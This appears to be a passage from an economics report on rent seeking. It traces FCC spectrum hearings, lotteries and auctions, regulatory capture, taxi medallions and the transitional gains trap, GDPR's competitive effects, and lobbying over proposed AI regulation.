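From 1927, applicants competed in comparative hearings, where officials decided which would best serve the "public interest". A broadcaster might promise certain kinds of programmes, and a phone company might show that it could build a network quickly. *Where Do We Go from Here?*, a 1997 study for Congress by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, calls the standard imprecise and notes that it gave officials no way to choose between equally good claims. Applicants learned what officials wanted to hear and their applications began to look alike, so trivial differences could matter, as when one would-be broadcaster gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival.

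An applicant who lost before an administrative law judge could appeal to a review board, then to the commissioners and the courts, and some cases took more than a decade. Applicants paid lawyers and engineers to prepare applications, litigate and lobby. Kwerel and Strack (2001) point out in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that this work was valuable to the applicants but largely useless to society.

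The winner paid nothing for the licence and could usually sell it. This weakens the best argument for hearings, that they find the most suitable company. If the winner soon sells to the highest bidder, years of comparing applicants have made little difference to who runs the station. Kwerel and Felker (1985), two FCC staff members, argued that an auction would usually give a licence to whoever would eventually have held it under the existing methods, so the methods would differ mainly in cost. They expected auctions to be the cheapest for both the commission and society, because charging for licences reduces the number of applicants.

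Resale does not always correct a bad initial assignment of licences, though. A company that needs dozens of neighbouring licences may have to bargain for years with owners who hold out for more money.

### Nearly 400,000 applications

For cellular telephones, the FCC divided the country into 734 local markets with two licences in each. It held hearings for the first 30 markets. Kwerel and Williams report in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that these hearings took an average of two years for each licence open to companies other than the local telephone company, even though the FCC had streamlined the procedure. Congress had authorized lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them for the remaining licences, more than 1,400 in all, between 1984 and 1989.

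Each citizen could enter the lottery once in each market. Applicants had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a telephone system. Regulators often use such requirements to discourage speculators, but this one created business for "application mills", firms that sold standard engineering plans and financial documents to people who wanted to enter. The FCC did not charge for applications until 1987. It received nearly 400,000 of them, and the shelves broke at its processing centre in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania.

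Hazlett estimates that these applications wasted between $500 million and $1 billion in total, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 each. When 500 people submit engineering plans for the same licence, at least 499 of the plans are useless. The winner's plan may be useless too if the winner sells the licence to a phone company that has its own plans.

The rent went to the lottery winners, some of whom made tens of millions of dollars. Phone companies then had to buy up local licences to assemble national networks. The FCC noted in 1992 that brokers' fees alone had probably exceeded $1 billion, as much as the highest estimate of what the applications cost. But some of this cost came from dividing the country into 734 licence areas, so an auction of the same licences would not have avoided all of it.

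### How much of the prize did applicants use up?

Hazlett and Robert Michaels used the cellular lotteries for one of the few direct tests of rent dissipation. In a 1993 article, they compared what applicants spent with the licences' value, which they estimated from sales between owners. Coggins (1992), in *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy*, cites an earlier version and reports that dissipation was "often far from complete", even in a setting that favoured it.

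Conditions favoured rent seeking because almost anyone could enter and the prizes were large. One of the two licences in each market was reserved for local telephone companies, so the others probably attracted more than 500 applications each on average. In Tullock's lottery with r = 1, 500 contestants would together spend 99.8% of the prize's value. In the laboratory, groups of only nine people spent almost three times the prize's value.

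Hazlett wrote in a later article that the Treasury lost several times as much as the applicants spent. If the licences were worth four times the spending, for example, the dissipation rate was 25%. In 1990 the rural licences, which the FCC awarded by lottery, were worth about $10 billion. Even if applicants had spent the full $1 billion on rural licences alone, the dissipation rate at that valuation would have been only 10%.

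The 1990 prices are probably the wrong comparison, because people had to apply before they knew how popular mobile phones would become. Licence prices rose almost continuously between 1985 and 1990. Suppose 500 people each spent $2,000 applying for a licence that everyone expected to be worth $1 million. Together they would have spent as much as the licence was expected to be worth, but if it turned out to be worth $10 million, the dissipation rate would look like 10%.

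The rules also limited spending. Each applicant could enter only once per market, so total spending could grow only if more people applied. In laboratory contests, by contrast, people overspend by buying too many tickets. If a licence was worth $5 million, one chance in 500 was worth $10,000, but an application cost only $2,000. Another 2,000 people should have applied, which would have reduced the value of each chance to $2,000. Many of those who stayed out had presumably never heard of the lottery, or did not want to risk $2,000 on such long odds.

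Given these explanations, a dissipation rate that was low in the first lottery for a new technology may not stay low once everyone knows what the licences are worth, or once applications become cheaper to write, as they may with AI. But the cellular lotteries show that open entry and hundreds of contestants do not guarantee full dissipation, which fits what del Rosal found in other studies.

### Why a bid is not wasted

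The FCC opened its first auction on 25 July 1994, offering ten national licences for paging services. It sold them for $617 million after five days and 47 rounds of bidding. By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009).

Suppose a licence up for auction is worth $100 million to one firm and $80 million to its closest rival. The rival stops bidding at about $80 million. The winner pays the Treasury that sum and gains about $20 million, while the losers pay only the cost of preparing their bids. A firm improves its chances by offering more money, which the government can spend or use to cut taxes. In the all-pay auction of the contest models, the losers also lose what they bid, which is often lawyers' time that nobody can get back.

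A fee could in theory do the same job as an auction. If the FCC charged $80 million for the licence, only one firm would have much reason to apply. But officials don't know what the licence is worth. Kwerel and Williams note that if officials set the fee too high, nobody applies, and if they set it too low, several firms apply and compete for the licence again. Bidding in an auction sets the price, so officials don't have to guess it.

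Kwerel and Strack argue that auction bids don't raise what phone users pay, because a firm charges whatever price earns it the most, whether it bought its licence or got it free. They report that cellular companies that had received free licences charged no less than competitors that had bought theirs. If they are right, the auction takes the rent from the licence holder rather than from its customers.

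Auctions were also faster. The table shows the average time from application to award that the FCC reported to Congress, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

| Method | What applicants did | Main waste | Who received the rent | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Argued that they would best serve the public | Legal and engineering work, long delays | The winning applicant | 720 days |
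| Lottery | Filed technical and financial documents | Hundreds of duplicate applications, costly resale | Whoever was lucky | 412 days |
| Auction | Offered money | Preparing bids, defaults | Mostly the Treasury | 233 days |

The worst early problems arose when the government tried to do something besides sell to the highest bidder. Congress wanted small businesses to win licences, so the FCC reserved one set of mobile phone licences for them and let the winners pay over ten years. They bid $10.2 billion, or $1.35 per megahertz per person covered, compared with $0.51 in an earlier auction of similar licences. Several winners then defaulted, and one that owed $1.3 billion for 43 licences sought bankruptcy protection.

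The easy credit may have encouraged small companies to bid too much, since they could keep a licence if its value rose and go bankrupt if it fell, leaving the government with much of the loss. During a bankruptcy, disputes over who owned the licence could leave the frequencies idle.

### What the $17 billion measures

Hazlett and colleagues use a "rule of thumb" to estimate that auctions have saved the United States about $17 billion. This is more likely an estimate of the harm avoided by raising less money through taxes than of the rent seeking that auctions prevented, even though the paper is about replacing wasteful hearings and lotteries.

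The figure is 32% of the $52.6 billion that bidders paid. Economists often assume that each dollar of tax costs the economy around 30 cents beyond the dollar itself, because taxes discourage work and investment. A government that raises a dollar from an auction can collect a dollar less in tax and avoid that loss. Hazlett had mentioned this benefit in 1998, separately from the saving in rent seeking.

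If this reading is right, the $17 billion is a poor measure of the waste that auctions eliminated, because the saving would have been just as large if hearings and lotteries had cost applicants nothing. The best estimate of such waste is still the $500 million to $1 billion for the cellular applications, which covers only one service over a few years.

### Why auctions took 67 years

People proposed charging for radio licences almost as soon as the hearings began. A committee of the American Bar Association suggested a fee in 1927. In 1951 a law student, Leo Herzel, proposed auctions, and an FCC chief economist replied that such ideas were "merely the fashion of economists to amuse themselves". The economist Ronald Coase made the case for auctions in 1959. Presidents of both parties later asked for them, but Congress refused until 1993.

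Coase thought at first that the government had never considered using prices. This may have been partly true in 1959, but it can't explain why Congress kept rejecting the idea for another three decades.

The government could have sold licences and still required broadcasters to serve the public, or used the proceeds to pay for the programmes it wanted. Defenders of free licences said that broadcasters provided this service in exchange for the licence, but Hazlett cites research showing that they mostly failed to provide the promised services.

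Hazlett argues that licences were free because this benefited both broadcasters and politicians. Broadcasters received a valuable privilege and protection from new competitors, while politicians gained influence over an industry that decided how much publicity they got. The Constitution prevents the government from telling newspapers what to print, but courts allowed more control over broadcasters, partly because broadcasters used scarce public frequencies without paying. Selling the licences would have weakened that argument. In 1987 John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for broadcasting, said that if broadcasters lost their duty to cover issues fairly, he might consider making them pay for their frequencies.

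Congress's decisions support this account. In 1981 it accepted lotteries but not auctions, although a lottery raises no money. Hazlett argues that lotteries were safer for broadcasters because they did not establish that the rent belonged to the Treasury. When Congress allowed auctions in 1993, it exempted broadcasting. It then decided to give existing television stations new digital licences for free. Estimates of their value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion, yet the Senate voted 64 to 25 and the House 408 to 16 against auctioning them.

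Those votes make an honest mistake hard to believe, but they don't show that politicians wanted control over programmes. Broadcasters were a powerful lobby with a free asset to protect, and that alone could explain the votes. The FCC also very rarely took a licence away because of what a station broadcast. Hazlett replies that the threat could work without being carried out, because a station had so much to lose. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

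By 1993, mobile phones had become worth more than broadcasting, and politicians had few reasons to care what people said on them. Congress also wanted money to reduce the deficit. The auction law gave advantages to small businesses and other favoured groups, so legislators kept some influence over who got licences. Hazlett also thinks that the new president, Bill Clinton, won over the committee chairs by deferring to them on other matters.

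### Competing over what the government sells

An auction removes much of the reason to lobby over who gets a licence. But firms can still lobby over which frequencies the government sells, when it sells them and what the buyer must do.

In the earlier example, one firm valued the licence at $100 million and its rival valued it at $80 million. Suppose the first firm persuades the FCC to add a technical requirement that the firm already meets but that would cost the rival $50 million. The rival would then stop bidding at $30 million instead of $80 million, saving the first firm $50 million. The first firm would be willing to spend almost that much on lobbying for the requirement, and this spending would be as wasteful as money spent on competing at a hearing.

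In December 1993, before the first spectrum auction, the FCC was planning to give four companies free licences as a reward for developing new services. A speaker at a congressional hearing said the three most valuable were worth at least $500 million and perhaps more than $2 billion (*FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions*, 1994). New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* argues that lawmakers have continued to give private interests valuable spectrum rights for free.

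Some auction conditions have a good public purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Management*, the FCC required the buyer of one block of frequencies in an auction that ended in 2008 to accept any suitable device on its network. It offered another block for at least $1.3 billion to a buyer who would build a network shared with emergency services, but that block did not sell. A condition can benefit the public and still give some bidders an advantage, so its existence does not prove that anyone was seeking a rent.

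Decisions about how licensees may use a band can matter even more. In the early 1990s, a UHF television licence in Los Angeles cost less than $6 million per megahertz, while cellular licences sold for $70 million to $160 million per megahertz. A television station that won permission to offer phone service could therefore profit greatly. In this case society would also have gained. Kwerel and Williams estimated that letting one Los Angeles station switch could produce a net benefit of more than $1 billion.

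High bids are also weak evidence that the government has made the right decision. Hazlett and Muñoz (2006), in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies*, point out that rules favouring a monopoly make licences more valuable but leave society worse off. In this report's opening example, the government could auction protection from competition for up to $90 million a year. That would stop firms from wasting money on lobbying for it, but customers would still pay $11 instead of $10, and the $5 million deadweight loss would remain.

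### Waste through delay

When firms fight over how to use a band, the delay can cost more than the lobbying. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz around 5.9 GHz for short-range radio links that would let vehicles warn one another of danger. Few vehicles used them. In 2013 the FCC proposed opening the band to Wi-Fi, which cable and technology companies wanted and many carmakers and transport agencies opposed. The FCC did not decide until 2020, when it gave 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and left 30 megahertz for vehicles. Opponents sued, and lost in 2022.

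Nobody had an exclusive right to the band, so nobody could sell it. If a company had owned the frequencies, the Wi-Fi firms could have offered it money, which it would have given up by refusing. The opponents of Wi-Fi gave up no such payment when they asked the FCC to wait. Economists use the term "anticommons" for a resource that goes underused because too many parties can block its use.

If a dollar is worth 5% less for each year it is delayed, a seven-year delay destroys about 30% of a band's value. For a $10 billion band, that is about $3 billion, even if nobody spends anything on lobbying. This loss would not appear in lobbying records or in a dissipation rate based on contestants' spending.

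Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. Engineers needed time to test whether Wi-Fi would interfere with safety messages, and a wrong decision could have led to deaths. Only the delay beyond what a careful decision required was waste, and that excess is hard to measure.

The largest estimate of loss from American radio policy has the same problem. Kwerel and Williams cite a 1991 study that put the cost of delay in introducing cellular phones at more than $86 billion, at least 86 times what people spent on lottery applications. But the FCC's slow planning caused much of the delay, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole cost to rent seeking.

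Congress has also delayed auctions by failing to renew the FCC's power to hold them. That power expired in March 2023 for the first time since 1993, and Congress did not fully restore it until July 2025, when it passed a law extending the power until 30 September 2034. The law also requires the government to find 800 megahertz for commercial use but excludes two ranges of frequencies important to the military, 3.1–3.45 GHz and 7.4–8.4 GHz.

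## Entry and compliance rules that protect existing firms

A rule that applies to every firm in an industry can still create a rent if some firms can bear its cost and others can't. The firms that gain are harder to identify than with a licence, which has a known holder.

Suppose one large firm sells 80 million units of a product each year, twenty small firms sell 500,000 each, and every firm earns $1 a unit. The government then requires each seller to pass an annual audit that costs $2 million, whatever the seller's size. The audit costs the large firm 2.5 cents a unit. It costs each small firm $4 a unit, four times what the firm earns, so all twenty close.

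The small firms used to sell 10 million units between them. If the large firm picks up more than 2 million of those sales, it recovers the cost of its audit. If it picks up 6 million, it is $4 million a year better off, and it can probably also raise its price because its rivals are gone.

A fixed cost such as an audit helps a large firm only if it drives rivals out or stops new ones from starting. If the audit cost only $400,000, each small firm would still earn $100,000 a year and stay open. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of making one more unit, so the small firms would keep selling as much as before at the same price, and the large firm would have spent $400,000 without gaining anything.

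### Raising rivals' costs

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the theory concerns costs that grow with output. The standard model comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm sets the price, and many small firms each produce until another unit would cost more than that price. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, because it could keep its output the same and earn more on every unit.

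If the dominant firm does keep its output the same, a small increase in costs raises the price by about

Δp = Δc / (1 + ε / [(1 − σ)η])

where Δc is the rise in the small firms' cost of making another unit, ε is the elasticity of demand, η is the elasticity of the small firms' supply, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. A rule that adds 60 cents to the small firms' unit costs then raises the price by 30 cents. If the rule adds only 10 cents to the dominant firm's costs, that firm gains 20 cents a unit. But if ε is 5, because buyers can easily switch to something else, the price rises by only 10 cents and the dominant firm just breaks even.

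Salop and Scheffman mention an American case in which, according to Oliver Williamson's analysis, an industry-wide wage contract had this effect. Higher wages hurt the small firms more than the large ones because the small firms relied more on labour.

Using regulation to raise rivals' costs has advantages over selling below cost until they give up. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if its rivals survive. A rule is also hard to reverse, which makes the threat more believable. Every firm in an industry can gain from a cost that falls on all of them equally if new competitors can't easily enter, buyers hardly cut back when prices rise, and the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost does.

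### Who asks for the rules?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The American oil industry wanted import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to it. Stigler's explanation was that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer who opened a refinery. An industry with political power would therefore rather control entry than receive cash. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

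Stigler's best evidence comes from the limits that every state placed on truck weights in the early 1930s. Railways stood to gain from strict limits wherever trucks could take their business, which was mainly on short journeys. Across 48 states, Stigler found that the limits were stricter where the average rail journey was shorter, and looser where farmers owned more trucks and where more of the roads had a good surface. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more directly, by allowing a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

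The result for road surfaces is also consistent with states protecting their roads, a public purpose. For the heavier, six-wheel trucks, though, the links with railways and farmers remained statistically significant, while the link with road surfaces was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Economists now call this idea regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, which seems fair. Railways, farmers and truckers wanted different things, so "the industry" did not simply get its way. Political favours also do not always go to the largest firms. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler explained that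 small firms have more influence in politics than they would have in an unregulated market.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), described another way such rules arise. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that regulated industries did not always oppose expensive rules. Some firms feared he would succeed in removing those rules.

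His explanation uses laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, so the bootleggers never have to explain themselves. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

The theory is persuasive about how such laws pass, but it is easily misused. A bootlegger's support for a rule is not evidence for or against the Baptists' case. In the audit example, suppose the audits prevent injuries that cost $50 million a year. Even if society lost the whole $10 million that the small firms used to earn, on top of the $2 million audit, the rule would be well worth it. Exempting the small firms would preserve competition but give up about a ninth of the benefit if their products are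 equally dangerous.

Real rules often have this mixture of effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Few people would abolish drug testing because it favors large companies.

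As with the conditions attached to spectrum auctions, a firm may benefit from a rule it didn't seek, since almost any fixed cost takes up a smaller share of a large firm's revenue. Lobbying against an exemption for small firms would be better evidence of rent seeking. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a large firm may reasonably fear that one careless rival will frighten customers away from the whole industry.

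### The transitional gains trap

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, explained why protection often seems to do little for the people it protects. People already in the industry when the protection begins gain from it, but the price of access to the protection then rises to include that gain. Later entrants pay that price and do no better than they would elsewhere.

The taxi driver in the earlier example earns $55,000 a year, including a rent of $15,000. If investors expect a return of 5%, the right to an extra $15,000 a year is worth $300,000. The first driver can sell the licence for that amount and retire. The second driver borrows $300,000 to buy it, pays $15,000 a year in interest, and is left with $40,000. Riders still pay the higher fares, but the second driver doesn't gain from them.

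If the city then lets anyone drive a taxi, the second driver's earnings fall to $40,000 before interest and the licence becomes worthless, but the driver still owes $300,000. The first driver, who made the whole gain, loses nothing. The second driver will fight hard to keep the licence system, even though it never paid that driver more than other work would have.

Compensating licence owners seems fair, but it may not be worth the cost. If the city borrows at 5% to buy each licence for $300,000, it pays $15,000 a year in interest, which equals what riders save on the trips they already take. These amounts cancel out, so the net benefit is the deadweight loss eliminated as people take more trips. However, raising $15,000 in taxes costs the economy about another $4,500, at 30 cents per dollar. The eliminated deadweight loss is larger than that only if the number of trips grows by more than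 60%. This calculation leaves out any money that owners would otherwise have spent defending their licences. It also leaves out a cost, since a government that reliably compensates the holders of old privileges makes new ones more attractive to seek.

The trap can arise without a licence that people can sell. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, Tullock (1986) describes Alaska's first idea for its oil revenue, which was to divide it among residents. Any American may move to Alaska, so people would have kept arriving until living there was only slightly better than living elsewhere. Wages would have fallen and housing rents would have risen. Early residents would have received most of the gain, and landlords some of the rest.

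### Taxi medallions before and after Uber

Taxi medallions were Tullock's main example, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. A medallion is a metal plate on a cab's hood that permits the cab to pick up passengers in the street. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* says New York froze the number of licences at 13,595 in 1937, after unemployed workers had poured into the trade and caused congestion, fare wars and unsafe driving. The number soon fell to 11,787 and stayed there until the 1990s. By 2015 it was 13,587, still slightly below the original limit.

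Washington did not limit the number of cabs and had almost 900 taxis per 100,000 residents, while New York and Chicago, which did, had about 230 to 250, according to the Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated?* The cities differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that ending the limits could have increased taxi trips by far more than 60%.

By 2013, a fleet medallion for a New York taxi sold for $1.2 million. Medallions for individual owners, who had to drive a minimum number of shifts themselves, sold for about $200,000 less. Buyers evidently took the details of the rules into account when deciding what to pay, as Tullock's argument predicts.

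Uber arrived in New York in 2011 with cars that passengers ordered by phone and that did not need medallions. By the end of 2016, the price of a fleet medallion had roughly halved, to $625,000. The average medallion price reached a low of $79,106 in May 2021, according to Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. In October 2026, *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026) put the price at around $100,000.

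Uber probably did not cause the whole fall. Prices kept rising for at least two years after it arrived, and the city also licensed a new class of taxi for the outer boroughs. Bagchi found that medallion prices were lower when more people searched online for Uber, but thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to isolate the effect of any one change. A *New York Times* investigation by Brian Rosenthal traced much of the devastation to industry leaders who had pushed prices up artificially. One driver who made about $30,000 that year signed a contract requiring him to pay $1.7 million.

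But medallion prices also collapsed in Chicago and Philadelphia, which a bubble in New York can't explain. Chicago medallions had lost about 80% of their value by 2016. The Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* (2025) lists several sales at $15,000 each in a city where Planetizen had reported prices of $400,000. Lenders may have inflated prices in those cities too, but competition from ride-hailing is the simpler explanation for a collapse in all three.

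New York City had also taken some of the rent. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the city made $855 million by selling medallions and that the state's attorney general was seeking $810 million from it for inflating their price. An auction does not remove the transitional gains trap, although it works well for radio licences, because the treasury makes the first gain and the buyers have paid in advance for protection that the government may later withdraw.

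Relief has been much smaller than the losses. The city created programmes to reduce owners' debts and added $3.9 million to its fiscal 2026 budget for medallion loan guarantees (Drepaul 2026, *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Preliminary Plan*). The average yellow cab driver now takes home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax (Khalifeh 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*). The city's taxi commission has suggested regular fare increases, which would help these drivers. But if the increases made medallions more valuable, future buyers would pay for them in advance through a higher purchase price.

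### What the owners spent on defence

At $1 million each, New York's medallions were worth about $13.6 billion. Newsday's *Cab industry donors going strong for de Blasio* reported that the taxi industry gave more than $350,000 to Bill de Blasio's campaign for mayor. De Blasio had opposed the new taxis for the outer boroughs. The donations were less than 0.003% of the medallions' value, which makes this another example of the Tullock paradox. The industry had other political spending, but even a hundred times the donations would have been a small share of the value at risk.

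The Sunlight Foundation calculated in *Will Big Taxi's massive political spending advantage leave ride-sharing groups stranded?* (2014) that taxi companies had given state legislators at least $3,500 for every dollar from Uber, Lyft and Sidecar. It suggested that this might explain why at least 12 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced rules to limit the newcomers that year. However, the ratio covers donations since 1990, and the newcomers did not exist for most of that time. Insurance associations also spent $6.1 million on lobbying in California over two years while backing tighter rules for ride-hailing, compared with $384,000 from the three ride-hailing companies.

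Taxi owners did not support every rule that would have protected them. In 2015, Mayor de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth for a year. A spokesman for a coalition of 5,300 medallion owners said the coalition opposed the limit (Insurance Journal, 2015). The spokesman was responding to a suggestion that donations had bought the proposal, so he had a reason to distance the owners from it.

Ride-hailing has since become an established industry. In 2018 New York's leaders turned down an offer of $100 million for struggling taxi drivers, a decision Lyft called "baffling" (quoted in Fleishman 2018). The city council then capped new licences for ride-hailing cars, which gave the cars already on the road some protection from new competitors. In 2026 Uber was the second-largest lobbying client in New York State, at $10.3 million, according to Streetsblog. Waymo, which wants to bring driverless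 taxis to the state, spent $1.1 million, and the governor dropped a plan to let it in. Most of Uber's money went to a campaign about insurance, so these figures don't show that Uber paid to keep Waymo out.

### Europe's data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, shows how a rule with a serious public purpose can change competition. It requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see and delete the data firms hold about them. Some compliance costs, such as legal advice and new software, are largely fixed.

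Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. This is good evidence that the GDPR gave large firms a short-run advantage, but it does not support the common claim that the law permanently concentrated the whole market.

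The effect on apps seems to have been larger. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of the store, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third matters less than it sounds. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Their model implies that, in the long run, the rules reduce both app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third. The estimated loss of benefit does not account for the value of better privacy.

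Investment in the EU also fell relative to the United States. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding for technology firms in the two places before and after the rules took effect. In their early estimates, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. This comparison overstates the worldwide loss if some investors moved their money to American firms.

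The privacy benefits are real but harder to value. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that an intermediary serving online travel companies observed 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR, because some people used their new right to refuse tracking. Some of them had probably already been deleting the files that websites use to track them, so they gained more convenience than privacy. The remaining consumers were easier to track over long periods and worth more to advertisers.

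In a 2024 study of cloud-computing customers, Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng estimated that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less than similar American firms. They calculated that this was equivalent to the effect of a 20% rise in the cost of data. The reduction in storage may count as a lost input for firms, but it also served one of the law's purposes, which was for firms to hold less personal data, and it left less data that could leak.

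None of these studies estimates the value of privacy, so they can't settle whether the GDPR's benefits exceeded its costs. They also provide little evidence that large firms wanted it. American technology companies lobbied to weaken the rules before the EU adopted them in 2016, yet Google and Facebook still gained market share relative to many smaller competitors.

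## The contest over AI regulation

Unlike the technology companies that fought Europe's data protection rules, some leading American AI developers are asking for regulation, while others are paying to prevent it. They are competing over five main issues.

| Issue | Who would gain | Who would pay | Does it create a limited privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | Developers that sell nationwide | People whom stricter state laws protect | No, every developer benefits |
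| Approval before release | The public, if tests catch dangerous models | Developers, and customers who have to wait | Only if approvals are scarce |
| Liability for harm | People whom a model harms | Developers, then their customers | No, it is only a cost |
| Export controls on AI chips | Developers with Chinese rivals | Chipmakers and their foreign customers | Yes, if officials license individual sales |
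| Public contracts | The chosen suppliers | Taxpayers | Yes, few suppliers win |

Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Three major proposals would regulate the most advanced models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### One set of rules or fifty

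Federal override of state AI laws was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz failed to get it through Congress that year, and President Trump then tried to stop states from regulating AI by executive order. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia refused and won a race for the state Senate.

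The public's loss from an override depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose 20 states each require an annual safety report that costs a developer $100,000. If Congress replaces these with one equally demanding national report, each developer saves $1.9 million a year and the public loses nothing. If Congress replaces them with nothing, each developer saves $2 million a year, but the public loses whatever protection the reports gave. Developers gain almost as much from the first law as from the second, so their support for an override is weak evidence of which one they want.

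An override could also help small developers most, because filing twenty state reports costs a startup as much as it costs a large firm. The usual argument that compliance costs protect large firms therefore counts against a patchwork of state rules as well as against strict federal ones.

Every developer would benefit from an override, so each has a reason to let others pay for the campaign. The largest group that wants one is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm together, gave $50 million of that, and Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. These four people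 supplied about 93% of the money, which is roughly the pattern the theory of groups predicts when a few members have the most to gain. A venture capital firm has more reason to lead the campaign than any one startup does, because it owns parts of many AI companies and so collects more of the shared benefit.

### Liability, chips and contracts

One of the three federal proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This creates no privilege to compete for. Unlike the cost of an audit, a developer's expected liability grows with the use of its models, so liability doesn't automatically favour large firms. It may even favour small ones, because a company with $50 million in assets that causes $2 billion of damage can pay only $50 million, while a much larger one has to pay the full amount. A law that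 protected developers from such claims would benefit all of them at the expense of the people they harm.

Export controls have a security purpose, but they also affect competition. When Chinese developers can't buy the best chips, their American competitors gain and chipmakers lose sales. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed export controls among its main lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The amount of lobbying probably depends on the form of the controls. A complete ban leaves nothing to apply for, but if officials approve sales one by one, as they did under some of the import licensing that Krueger studied, every chipmaker has a reason to try to win them over.

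Government contracts are the most familiar prize. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Most of that sum would pay for work. If costs and an ordinary profit came to 90% of the full $200 million, the rent would be $20 million.

Anthropic also offered two of its products to all three branches of government for $1. A firm that competes on price gives up part of its rent to the taxpayer, like a bidder in a spectrum auction, and wastes far fewer resources than one that competes through lobbyists. The government's gain could be temporary, though, if agencies come to depend on a product and its price then rises.

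### A bill that requires approval

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Such a requirement, which critics often call a licence, would work very differently from a taxi medallion if the regulator approved every model that passed a test. One developer's approval would not make another's less likely, and developers trying to pass would spend mostly on testing and fixing their models.

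If the law allowed only three developers, a place among the three would be valuable because others were shut out, and a fourth developer would spend money persuading officials to choose it. A test open to every developer can also make places scarce, for example if the regulator has staff to review ten models a year and developers submit thirty. A vague standard has a similar effect because applicants have to win over the officials who interpret it, as broadcasters did at the old radio hearings.

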